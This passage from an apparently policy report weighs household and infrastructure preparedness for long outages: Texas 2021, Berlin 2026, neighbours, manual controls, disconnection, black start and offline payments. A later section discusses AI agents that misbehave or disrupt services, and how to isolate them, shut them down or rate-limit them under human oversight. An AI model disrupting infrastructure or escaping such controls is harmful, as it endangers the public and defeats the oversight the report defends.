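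So researchers have not shown whether household supplies work. Clay and colleagues concluded that officials should consider this lack of evidence when they decide how to spend money. That is fair if the choice is between a leaflet campaign and, say, generators for care homes, but the lack of evidence is a poor reason for a family to stop keeping water.

A convincing trial would have to be large, and therefore expensive. Suppose that 10 percent of unprepared households run short of water in an outage, and that kits cut this to 5 percent. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 430 households with kits and 430 without, all of which had been through an outage. If one household in 20 has a serious outage in a given year, they would have to give kits to more than 8,000 households and follow them, along with as many without kits, for a year.

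Stored water obviously gives people something to drink, but it is uncertain how often they would otherwise have gone without. If shops reopen or tankers arrive the next morning, a kit does little more than save its owner some trouble. Kits matter most when help is late, and those events are also the hardest to study.

### Texas, February 2021: cold and carbon monoxide

A winter storm in February 2021 cut power to nearly 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses at its peak. Stipes reports in *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans* that 69 percent of Texans in the area served by the state's main grid lost electricity, for an average of 42 hours, and 49 percent lost running water, for an average of more than two days. Most of these outages lasted no longer than the 72 hours a standard kit should cover.

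The state's final count was 246 deaths, which Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down by cause:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Cold accounts for 161 of the deaths, almost two-thirds of the total, and 125 of those people were 60 or older. The table lists no deaths from thirst or hunger. The true total was probably higher. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate of four or five times the official figure, which was 151 at the time. That implies roughly 600 to 750 deaths, about three times the final count.

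Soleimani, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Household Adaptations to and Impacts from Electric Power and Water Outages*, asked people how they had coped. Of 154 who lost power, 54 used a fireplace or a heater that did not need electricity, 42 sat in their cars for warmth, 24 used a gas stove to heat the home, and nine burned furniture, garden waste or other fuels. Of 87 who lost water, 70 bought bottled water, 37 melted snow or ice, and 36 used water they had stored in the bath. The sample was small and recruited from Facebook groups. Respondents were whiter, better educated and far more often female than the population. People who had died or still had no internet access could not answer, so the survey has little information on those who coped worst.

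Some of these methods are deadly because burning charcoal, petrol or gas gives off carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell. ProPublica, working with The Texas Tribune and NBC News, found that more than 1,400 people sought emergency care for carbon monoxide poisoning that week, 42 percent of them children. Etenesh Mersha, in Houston, started the car in her attached garage to warm up and charge her phone. She and her seven-year-old daughter died, and her husband and son needed hospital treatment. The house had no carbon monoxide alarm, and no law required one.

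A carbon monoxide alarm costs as little as $15. In Minnesota, emergency visits for carbon monoxide poisoning fell from 411 to 226 a year in the seven years after the state began to require alarms in most homes. That fall wasn't compared with the trend in other states, so other things may have helped, but an alarm is probably the best item for its price that most official lists leave out. It should run on a battery. Generators belong outdoors, at least six metres from doors and windows, and never in a garage, even with the door open.

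Warnings alone haven't prevented carbon monoxide poisoning during power cuts. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that about 400 people went to emergency rooms with it when Hurricane Beryl cut power in Texas in July 2024. One family had been running a generator for air conditioning, so the danger exists in summer as well as winter.

A household without a safe heater can still slow the loss of heat. Four adults at rest give off about 400 watts in total, roughly as much as a small electric heater on its lowest setting, so sharing one small room with the door shut helps somewhat. Blankets and dry clothes help more. Someone old or ill is safer leaving early for a heated building than waiting to find out how cold the flat gets.

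### Berlin, January 2026

Early on Saturday, January 3, 2026, arsonists attacked a bridge carrying high-voltage cables near a power plant in south-west Berlin. The city's expert panel, the Expertenkommission, estimates that the attack affected about 45,000 households, with more than 100,000 people, and 2,200 businesses. It was snowing and below freezing. For the people who lost power, the result was much the same as if hackers had opened the breakers.

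Engineers restored power in stages. About 7,000 households had electricity again by 3:23 the next morning, according to the Senat von Berlin, the city government. More than half of the affected households still had no power at midday on Sunday. The outage lasted about four days, longer than the 72 hours the EU advises households to prepare for.

Many people left their homes. RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026) reports that the city checked more than 3,000 claims for hotel bills and repaid nearly €900,000, an average of at most about €300 per claim. If each claim came from a different household, about 7 percent of affected households claimed for a hotel stay. Refunds are a sensible way to get people out of cold flats quickly, but they are less useful to people who can't pay the hotel first.

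Information was also a problem. *Kommentar zum Berliner Stromausfall* says that most landlines failed and that the area's radio transmitter was off the air for part of the time. During that time, a battery radio was useful only if it could pick up a station from somewhere else. Keeping a battery radio is still reasonable advice, but it depends on broadcasters having backup power, which no household can check.

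Berlin had been warned by a power cut in its Köpenick area the previous September. Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Blackout Berlin* (2026) records a city legislator asking what officials had since done about sirens and public help points, Berlin's version of Ukraine's support points. In July the experts reported serious weaknesses in the city's disaster planning (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Experten* (2026)) and made seven main proposals with more than 150 measures (Deutschlandfunk's *Nach tagelangem Stromausfall in Berlin* (2026)). The official figures cover connections and hotel bills but not who had supplies at home, so the Berlin blackout was a much better test of the authorities than of household stocks.

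### People who depend on medical devices

Preparation matters most for people who could die within hours of losing power. They also have the hardest time preparing, because their devices use a lot of electricity. A battery lasts for

hours = stored energy / power used

A breathing machine for sleep apnoea might draw 40 watts, so a portable battery that stores 1,000 watt-hours would run it for 25 hours, or about three nights. A home oxygen machine that draws 300 watts would empty the same battery in just over three hours, and running it for three days would take 22 such batteries.

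A common size of portable oxygen cylinder holds about 680 litres, which lasts 5.7 hours for a patient who needs 2 litres a minute. Three days would take 13 cylinders. Few homes have room for that many, and storing so much oxygen increases the risk of fire. A realistic plan is therefore to keep enough oxygen for the first night and arrange beforehand where to go next. The patient needs a place to go that has its own generator, someone with a car, and a supplier who will deliver without being phoned.

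People who move into a care home are still at risk from outages. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes lost power or water, and *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* links the loss to a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher.

A reserve of ordinary medicine is much easier to keep, if the doctor and insurer allow it. *Disaster driven evacuation and medication* describes people who fled disasters without their tablets or prescriptions and could not remember what they took. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, at least 283 people reportedly died because existing illnesses got worse when they could not reach medical care. A written list of medicines and doses costs nothing, and a doctor can use it even when hospital records are unavailable, as they were in Ireland.

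### People who can't afford or store supplies

In the New York survey, 45 percent of households with incomes below $30,000 had a torch, food and water, compared with 58 percent of all households. Among Hispanic respondents, 29 percent of those who answered in Spanish had all three, compared with 52 percent of those who answered in English. Households in flats were also less likely than average to have them. A family living in one room may have nowhere to put 36 litres of water, and a family that runs out of money before the end of the month will eat its emergency food.

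This is easy to miss in American figures. *Association of US Households' Disaster Preparedness With Socioeconomic Characteristics, Composition, and Region* reports that 84 percent of households had a stock of food in 2017 and 96 percent had a vehicle available for evacuation. But only half of the households that received the questions answered all of them, and their median income was $76,400.

The same people may also be more likely to lose power. ProPublica cites a satellite data analysis that found Texas areas with a high share of residents of colour were four times as likely to lose electricity as mostly white areas. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans, 57 percent of the population, made up 72 percent of the carbon monoxide cases. Few poorer families had relatives who could take them in, and some did not know that public warming centres existed.

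Advice to buy supplies does little for these households. Cities could hand out water containers and alarms, or landlords could keep a shared stock in the basement. There is a good argument for spending public money on these households first, because giving a kit to a family that already has one changes nothing. A campaign that reaches mostly comfortable households still helps by shortening the queue for water tankers.

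### What neighbours add

In Soleimani's survey, 33 of the 154 people without power stayed with relatives or friends, and three went to a warming centre. Eleven got water from a community organisation and two from the government. Respondents who felt connected to their neighbourhood were somewhat less likely to sit in a car for warmth. This result is weak because the researchers ran more than 300 such comparisons, and about 17 would look this strong by chance.

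The best-known research on neighbours and survival concerns the Chicago heat wave of July 1995, which killed about 700 people. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two adjacent districts in his 2002 book *Heat Wave*. Both had many poor older people living alone, but the death rate in North Lawndale was about ten times that in South Lawndale. Klinenberg interviewed residents and attributed the difference to street life. South Lawndale was full of shops and people, so older residents went out and others noticed if they didn't. North Lawndale had lost most of its businesses, and many older people there were afraid to leave home.

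Two districts are a small sample, and these two differed in other ways. South Lawndale was mostly Latino, and Latino residents had low death rates across the city. Another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, objected that neighbourhood averages can't show why particular people died. A 1996 study by Jan Semenza and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 339 people who died with 339 survivors of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. People who lived alone had about twice the odds of dying, and those who had social contacts were less likely to die. Some of this is because people who are very ill see fewer friends, but illness probably doesn't explain all of it.

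In 2006, Christopher Browning and colleagues tested Klinenberg's explanation across the whole city. Deaths in 1995 were higher where shops and other businesses had declined, as Klinenberg had argued, but residents' ties to one another, measured by survey, made no clear difference. If open shops protected people, a blackout that shut them would remove part of that protection.

*Building Resilience* (2012), by the political scientist Daniel Aldrich, compares how communities recovered from the 1923 Tokyo earthquake, the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Places with stronger social ties generally recovered better, even after he allowed for damage and wealth. He and Yasuyuki Sawada later examined 133 Japanese municipalities hit by the 2011 tsunami and found lower death rates where ties were stronger, after accounting for the height of the wave.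 Both studies used indirect measures of social ties, such as voter turnout or crime rates, which also reflect how well a town is governed.

After Hurricane Sandy, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed about 2,000 people in the affected region. People more often got help from friends, relatives and neighbours than from government agencies. Those in places that had recovered slowly trusted their neighbours less. The survey took place months after the storm, so low trust may have been a cause of the slow recovery, a result of it, or both.

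Close-knit groups can also shut others out. In the Indian villages Aldrich studied, councils that were good at obtaining aid often left out Dalits, widows and newcomers. In New Orleans, well-organised neighbourhoods used their influence to keep out trailers for people who had lost their homes. In Tokyo in 1923, vigilante groups murdered thousands of Koreans because of false rumours that Koreans were poisoning wells and starting fires.

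None of the research tested a programme that creates ties where there were few, so it doesn't establish that a street party or a neighbourhood app would save lives. But neighbours can check on people faster than someone who has to travel. If 2 percent of the 45,000 households in the Berlin outage had someone who needed a daily check, that would mean 900 visits a day. At 20 minutes each, including travel, they would take 300 hours, a full day's work for 38 people. A neighbour on the same staircase can do each check in five minutes without a phone or a car.

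Neighbours can do this only if they know which homes to visit. A list of friends will miss newcomers and anyone who has fallen out with the rest of the building. Knocking on every door takes a little longer but reaches these people too. It also means that nobody has to put their illness on a public register, which some would refuse to do.

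## Which measures would help if AI were the cause

Household supplies and help from neighbours can get people through the first days, but utilities, hospitals, suppliers and governments have to restore services. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of the large failures so far, so evidence about what would help has to come from failures with other causes.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Cause | How long it lasted | Absent or doubtful | What carried people through | What ran short |
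|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage | Up to about 16 hours | Absent | Intact equipment, power from France and Morocco, generators | Phone-mast batteries, home oxygen, cash |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | Up to 328 days | Absent | Neighbours, generators, help from the mainland | Fuel, medicine, oxygen cylinders |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Cyberattack | 6 hours without power, almost a year without full automation | Both | Manual switches, experienced crews | Backup power at a control centre |
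| Kyivstar, 2023 | Cyberattack | About a week | Absent | Rival networks, loudspeakers, public Wi-Fi | Capacity on rival networks |
| American water systems, 2026 | Cyberattack | Hours to repair in Braham, at least a week of extra work by hand | Mostly absent | Water towers, operation by hand | Staff, and water pressure in some places |
| Irish hospitals, 2021 | Ransomware | Four months | Both | Paper, older staff, private hospitals | Patient information, rested staff |
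| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty file | Ten days for 99 percent of machines | Absent | Repairs by hand | Technicians |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Software defect | About 24 hours | Absent | Telephones, separate websites | Warnings, administrators' tools |
| Dutch certificates, 2011 | Break-in at a supplier | About two weeks | Doubtful | A postponed update, paper | Specialists |
| Estonian identity cards, 2017 | Weak keys | Seven months | Doubtful | A software update, Mobile-ID | Staff at service points |

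In about half of these cases, skilled people ran short before supplies did. CrowdStrike's customers needed technicians, and more fuel and bottled water would have done little for them. Doubt about whether computers were safe to use also slowed recovery. Irish engineers had a working decryption key within a week but still needed four months to recover, because they had to check the computers as well as unlock them.

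A failure caused by AI could involve many failed sites, false data and a missing supplier at the same time. No case combined all three. The water attacks hit many sites, attackers in Lviv falsified heating measurements, and Microsoft's customers lost their supplier.

### Three tests

A measure is more useful against an AI-driven failure if it still works when many sites fail at once, when data may be false, and when the failed supplier or AI is unavailable. The assessments below are judgments based on the cases, because nobody has tested these measures under all three conditions together.

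| Measure | Many sites fail at once | Data may be false | Supplier or AI unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | Work if each site has trained staff | Work with independent gauges | Work |
| Tanks, towers and batteries | Work until they need refilling | Work, but a false level can hide how fast they empty | Work |
| Disconnection | Works | Stops new interference but leaves old changes in place | Works if staff have tested it |
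| Offline backups | Limited by the number of crews | Work if they are older than the tampering | Usually work |
| Practised black start | Harder, because neighbouring grids may be down | Needs separate measurements | Works with private telephone links |
| Broadcast radio | Works | Listeners may believe a false announcement | Works while transmitters have power |
| Cash | Works until people run out | Works | Works, but cash machines may not |
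| Offline card payments | Work up to a spending limit | Depend on sound cryptographic keys | Work if the terminal has power |
| Non-AI procedures | Work if enough staff know them | Work with independent data | Work |

### Running equipment by hand

Manual controls would help most overall. Crews in Ukraine and Minnesota used them without waiting for help from the controllers' manufacturers. However, staff also need gauges that don't depend on the controller, or they may rely on false readings when they operate equipment by hand.

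Practice takes fairly little staff time. A utility that gives ten operators half a day of practice four times a year uses 160 working hours, about 8 percent of one full-time job. Switches and gauges cost extra. If the $3 billion that Jen Easterly proposed were split evenly among the roughly 50,000 American water systems that serve homes all year, each would get about $60,000, which could pay for a good deal of simple equipment but not a permanent employee.

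Tanks, towers and batteries work whatever caused the failure, but only until they need refilling or recharging. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns operators of essential services that they will compete for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders in a crisis. Finland keeps national fuel stocks equal to about five months of normal use, which reduces competition for fuel, but lorries still have to deliver it.

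The centre also advises operators to make sure nobody can control backup generators from a less important network. Otherwise, an attacker who got into the office computers could disable the generators before cutting the power.

### Disconnecting and rebuilding

Disconnecting a plant stops attackers and misbehaving AI agents from sending it more commands. The Australian guide describes six steps to prepare for disconnection. Operators list the few systems they need to deliver the service, then find out which customers are most critical and how much of the service those customers need. They group the systems by importance, record every outside connection, build points where staff can cut those connections, and write and test a plan.

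In the guide's example, a fictional electricity company first stops staff from logging in from off site. It then blocks remote logins from its own premises, cuts the link to the office network, drops its less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates its own control systems completely. Cutting connections in stages lets the company keep some normal business going while the threat is still uncertain.

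Disconnecting can also cause a failure. Control systems often get small services from the office network, such as the correct time or the addresses of other computers, and may stop without them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss something it shares with the rest. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan. Many operators will struggle even to list their outside connections, since they do not know all of them.

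An isolated plant stops getting security updates, outside experts can see less of what is happening there, and staff who carry files in on USB sticks may also bring in malicious software. Companies with equipment spread over a wide area may have to keep using another firm's cables, so they can't isolate themselves completely.

Disconnection does not undo earlier changes, so engineers also need an offline backup from before the tampering. Attackers had been inside Kyivstar for about seven months and inside the Irish health service for eight weeks, so 30 days of backups might not have included a clean copy in either case. For a small water company's controllers, a year of monthly backups would probably fit on one cheap drive, which staff should keep unplugged.

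Somebody may also have to disconnect the AI. Jackson (2026), a researcher at the American think tank RAND, observes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but shutting down a data centre because an AI agent running there is disrupting local services would be much more complicated. Many customers share a data centre, and the operator may struggle to tell whose program is causing the trouble. Jackson wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without switching off the others.

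### Restarting the grid

Black-start plants are useful after any total shutdown, but several failed in Spain in 2025 even though their data were accurate and nobody was interfering. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days.

Paying for plants that can start without power from the grid is a modest cost for a large grid. PJM, an American grid operator, paid about $70 million for these black-start services in 2022, a little over $1 for each of the 65 million people it serves. That does not cover practice at restarting the grid with false readings, which crews in the RADICS exercises found much harder than an ordinary restart. A region that expects to borrow power from its neighbours should also practise restarting without it.

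### Radio, cash and offline cards

One radio transmitter can reach millions of people without using the internet or mobile networks. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency has equipped 77 radio stations with backup generators and communications, and together they reach more than 90 percent of Americans. A similar station could have helped Berlin residents in January, when their area's transmitter was off the air for part of the blackout.

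However, listeners can't easily check who is speaking. In February 2013 attackers used factory passwords to break into the alert equipment of several American television stations, which then broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Few viewers can have believed it, but a false evacuation order would have been much more dangerous. Stations need a person who can confirm an alert with officials by telephone before repeating it.

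Cash works without a network, but only for people who have some and in shops that will take it. In October 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in shops. This right helps in an emergency because shops that take cash every day have change, a safe and staff who know how to handle cash.

The Nordic countries use little cash, so they have also worked on card payments that do not need a connection. Normally, a card terminal sends each purchase to the customer's bank for approval. In an offline payment, the chip on the card checks the PIN, and the terminal uses a digital signature to check that the card is genuine. The terminal stores the purchase and sends it to the bank when the connection returns.

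Sweden's central bank set July 1, 2026, as the deadline for enabling people to buy food, medicine and fuel with offline card payments during a disruption of up to seven days. Norway's national card scheme, BankAxept, and Denmark's, Dankort, also have offline backups. In Finland, a 2022 law created backup accounts so that customers could still make everyday payments if their bank's own systems stopped working.

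The bank can't check the customer's balance during an offline payment, so somebody has to cover purchases that the customer can't pay for. If a supermarket takes 2,000 offline payments a day, averaging €30, and 1 percent of them fail later, it loses €600 a day. If it closes instead, it loses €60,000 a day in sales and its customers go without food. A spending limit on each card reduces the losses from failed payments, but a family may then need more than one card to get through a week.

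Offline cards help when the network is down but the shop still has electricity, while cash can also work in a blackout. A large advance in factoring would also make forged cards a serious problem for offline payments, because many cards use RSA keys of at most 1,984 bits, slightly shorter than those of ordinary websites.

### Keeping a way to work without AI

Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep a way to restore service without AI, even though it will be less efficient and cost money to maintain. If engineers redesign a system so that it can't run without AI, a failure will be extremely difficult to fix. He also suggests limiting how fast an agent can act. For example, an agent limited to ten orders an hour can't order thousands of parts before anyone notices.

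AI may be least reliable in the emergencies where operators most want help. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems struggle with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions in their training. They propose limiting what the AI may do alone, with four kinds of human oversight for different tasks and levels of risk.

Human oversight requires people who know the work. In 2020, millions of Americans applied for unemployment benefits. Some states paid these using programs written in COBOL, an old computer language that few people still learned, and had to call programmers out of retirement. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) fears that AI will cause the same shortage in other essential jobs. Students will avoid careers they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop training people before AI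 can replace them.

The shortage could develop quickly. A control room needs about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week to staff one post around the clock, so two posts need between eight and nine. If a utility has 12 people who can do the work without AI, loses a tenth of them each year and trains nobody new, it will have fewer than eight after four years. The AI may have worked perfectly throughout, so nobody will have had a reason to notice the shortage.

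### Using AI to find and repair faults

AI can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered more than 150 companies and the US government $100 million in credits for its Mythos model. The companies could find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before the model's general release.

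In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 86 percent of the flaws and repaired 68 percent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. However, they worked on ordinary software, and a repair for an old controller would still have to be installed.

Using AI for repairs during an emergency is riskier, because the AI may run in a data centre that has lost power or may have caused the damage itself. A utility could reduce these risks by keeping an open-weight model from another developer on its own computers. But some of the most important checks, such as comparing a controller's software with a protected copy, don't require AI.

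AI can also write a mathematical proof that a program will never do a particular thing, such as open two valves at the same time. A small, separate program checks the proof, so engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. This makes proofs especially useful when people doubt their AI tools. But proofs cover only the dangers engineers thought of, and a proven program can still do the wrong thing if its sensors give false readings.

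### Three hundred water systems and ten crews

A simple example shows why local staff are so important when many sites fail together. Three hundred water systems lose their controllers at once. Each has 48 hours of water in storage, and a crew needs three hours to travel to a system and repair it. Crews work around the clock, and no system fails again. This scale is plausible. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition described the July attacks as hitting "hundreds of water systems", though CISA gave a lower count of more than 100 exposed systems.

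Twenty crews finish in 300 × 3 / 20 = 45 hours, just before the water runs out. Ten crews need 90 hours. They reach only 160 systems within the first 48, so 140 run dry, for an average of about 22 hours each. In general,

systems that run dry = *N* − *M* − *c* × *b* / *r*

where *N* is the number of failed systems, *M* is how many of them local staff can run by hand, *c* is the number of crews, *b* is the hours of storage and *r* is the hours per repair. If the result is negative, no system runs dry. With ten crews, 140 of the 300 systems, or 47 percent, would have to run by hand to keep water in every tower.

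If data may be false, crews also have to check each controller's program and search the backup for hidden changes. The assumed repair time in the table therefore rises to 12 hours.

| Hours per repair | Crews | Systems run by hand | Hours until crews have repaired all the others | Systems that run dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 140 |
| 3 | 10 | 180 | 36 | 0 |
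| 12 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 220 |
| 12 | 20 | 180 | 72 | 40 |

Without manual operation, it would take 75 crews to finish the 12-hour repairs in time. Few regions could afford to keep that many specialists ready for an event that may never happen.

Manual operation helps even if staff can pump only half the usual amount. The stored water then lasts 96 hours, and ten crews making three-hour repairs finish in 90 hours. But if staff wait 12 hours to start manual operation, the water lasts only 84 hours, and 20 systems run dry.

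The outcome could be worse than in the example, because many towers will be less than full and a town with two water workers can't run its pumps by hand around the clock for long. It could also be better, because residents can use less water and crews can go first to the towns with the least. To send crews in that order, someone would need to know how much water each town had left, from a source other than the failed controllers.

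### What the main proposals would do

CISA's CI Fortify programme, announced in May 2026, makes the most demanding assumptions. CISA says operators should expect telephone, internet and vendor connections to be unreliable in a conflict, and should assume that attackers already have some access to their control systems. They should prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reports. They should also practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation. CISA (2026) published the guidance on isolation with its Australian counterpart and the FBI on July 28, the day after the attacks in Minnesota.

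These are the right preparations for false data and missing suppliers, but CI Fortify is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to matter anyway, because insurers, courts and regulators may ask after an incident whether a company followed it (*CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026)). CISA offers to assess operators' plans, but its regional offices have lost many staff, and it had approval to hire only 329 people across the agency. Some of the advice also suits water companies poorly, because their networks, unlike power companies', aren't built to supply a hospital or a military base first in a shortage.

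The CSIS proposals, by Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concentrate on coordination. He wants a physical operations centre where federal agencies, the military and local governments can work together if digital communications fail, and he wants a lead agency with more authority, because CISA can't give orders to other departments. He also proposes more exercises with companies, free sharing of threat information, and money for defensive AI. He says little about how a plant would keep running without its computers. In the water example, his operations centre could send crews to the emptiest towers first, but it would not add crews or manual switches.

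Jackson's RAND paper covers measures for everyone from individuals to national governments. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. Jackson therefore expects AI accidents to become routine and proposes fallbacks as well as prevention. He warns that after an AI-caused blackout, power companies may have to clear "information debris" from their computers instead of fallen trees from their lines. Most of his measures work before anyone knows who or what caused the failure. He doesn't say which of his many options a government with limited money should fund first.

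Carnegie's *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that operators should build in resilience now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. It compares today's use of AI with utilities' decision in the 1990s to connect their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be there to step in if it fails. The paper also stresses that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A report by the American advocacy group ARI (2026) recommends making AI infrastructure an official critical sector, partly because existing rules do not manage its risks well.

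The proposals disagree most about how far to rely on AI for defence. Faulhaber and the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, want more defensive AI. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations based on discussions with nearly 70 people. Jackson and the Carnegie researchers worry more about what happens when the AI fails. These positions are compatible if operators use AI to find faults in advance but can still run the service without it. A government that had to choose would do better to start with manual operation and isolation, because the cases in Ukraine and Minnesota support them, while nobody has yet used AI to restore a utility under attack.

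The shortage of experts needs a separate solution. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of specialists with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis. Price wants programmes that preserve skills across essential occupations. The water example suggests that people who can run a pump are needed more than AI specialists, though an AI-driven failure would require both.

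### Objections

Prevention may be a better use of the money. Replacing the weak passwords that the July attackers exploited would have cost almost nothing, so operators should make fixes like that before buying anything else. Once they have made the cheap fixes, it is harder to decide whether to spend more on prevention.

In an invented example, a town has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its water to an attack and a 10 percent chance of losing it to a storm or a broken part. Each outage costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. Better security that halves the chance of a successful attack saves $5,000 a year, while a manual fallback that cuts the cost of every outage by a third saves $20,000. If AI made attacks five times as likely, security would save $25,000 and the fallback about $33,000. In a town that rarely had storms, security could save more than the fallback.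 But a fallback also reduces losses from ordinary breakdowns, a benefit that studies of cyberattacks alone will miss.

Fallbacks also decay as batteries wear out, lists go out of date and people forget what they learned. If a backup pump has a 20 percent chance of developing a hidden fault each year and staff test it once a year, it will be broken about 10 percent of the time on average. Monthly tests cut that to less than 1 percent. The best protection is to use the fallback for some ordinary work, such as running one pump by hand every month. An organisation that won't pay for practice should probably not buy the equipment, since a fallback that people wrongly expect to work can be worse than none.

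The most serious objection is that weather has done far more harm than hackers. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Puerto Rico's customers had lost about 3.4 billion hours of electricity because of Hurricane Maria by April 2018. That is about 2,500 times the maximum that Ukraine's customers could have lost in the 2015 cyberattack. A government that took money from flood defences or grid repairs to prepare for AI failures would be giving up well-documented benefits for uncertain ones.

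Past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because AI could remove the shortage of experts that has limited attackers. But nobody knows how much worse attacks will become, so it makes sense to prefer measures that are worth having even if the threat doesn't grow. Fist, Khan and colleagues use a similar standard in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where they say policies on automated AI research should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. Manual pumps, backup batteries for phone masts and practice at restarting the power grid after a total shutdown meet this standard because they also help after storms. The value of a reserve of AI specialists, or of a second system for checking AI models, depends much more on the threat being real.

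### Projections of a national loss lasting months

No modern country has lost electricity nationwide for months, so all estimates of the consequences are projections. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, published in December 2018 by the President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, considered an outage lasting weeks to months, affecting tens of millions of people across several states and possibly involving a cyberattack. The council, a group of senior executives and officials who advised the US government, interviewed more than 60 experts and concluded that existing plans and resources would not be enough.

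The council proposed "community enclaves" instead of relying on help from unaffected regions. These would be places with their own power where people could get water, medical care, food and information while still living at home. They resemble Ukraine's support points, but would have to provide far more for far longer. The council also recommended large regional exercises and an emergency communications system with its own power supply.

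A 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack that destroys 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The attack cuts power to 93 million people, some for a day or less and others for weeks. The projected cost to the American economy ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending mainly on how many generators the attackers damage and how long repairs take. The researchers designed the scenario to be extreme but possible and did not estimate how likely it was.

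Estimates of deaths are much weaker. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress that a year-long national blackout could kill up to 90 percent of Americans. No published model supports this number. It seems to originate in a 2008 hearing, where a congressman took it from a novel.

For comparison, Puerto Rico had an estimated 2,975 excess deaths among about 3.3 million people in the six months after Hurricane Maria. The same rate in a country of 340 million would mean about 300,000 deaths. This projection is also crude. It is too high for an outage alone because it includes deaths from the storm itself, but Puerto Rico had help from the mainland, and a whole country might get no outside help. The true toll of a national outage of that length could therefore be several times higher, though nobody knows by how much.

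Food would become the main danger if the loss spread worldwide and continued into the next harvest. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) modelled a global loss of electricity and industry, which would leave farmers without new fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They projected that yields of major crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while stocks lasted, and by 35 to 48 percent after that. An AI failure in one country would not cause these losses if ports and payments still worked, because farmers could import supplies.

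A purely digital failure would probably not last for months by itself, because the equipment would still be there and crews could run some of it by hand. It could last that long if attackers kept breaking the repaired systems, or if utilities needed AI to restart the grid and the AI needed power from the grid. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* proposes stress tests of AI infrastructure to find where one failure could spread in this way.

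The outage could also last for months if false commands destroyed equipment. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace, and countries have few spares. Protective relays that can't be changed remotely would make such damage much harder to cause, whether the command came from an attacker, a faulty AI system or an engineer's mistake.
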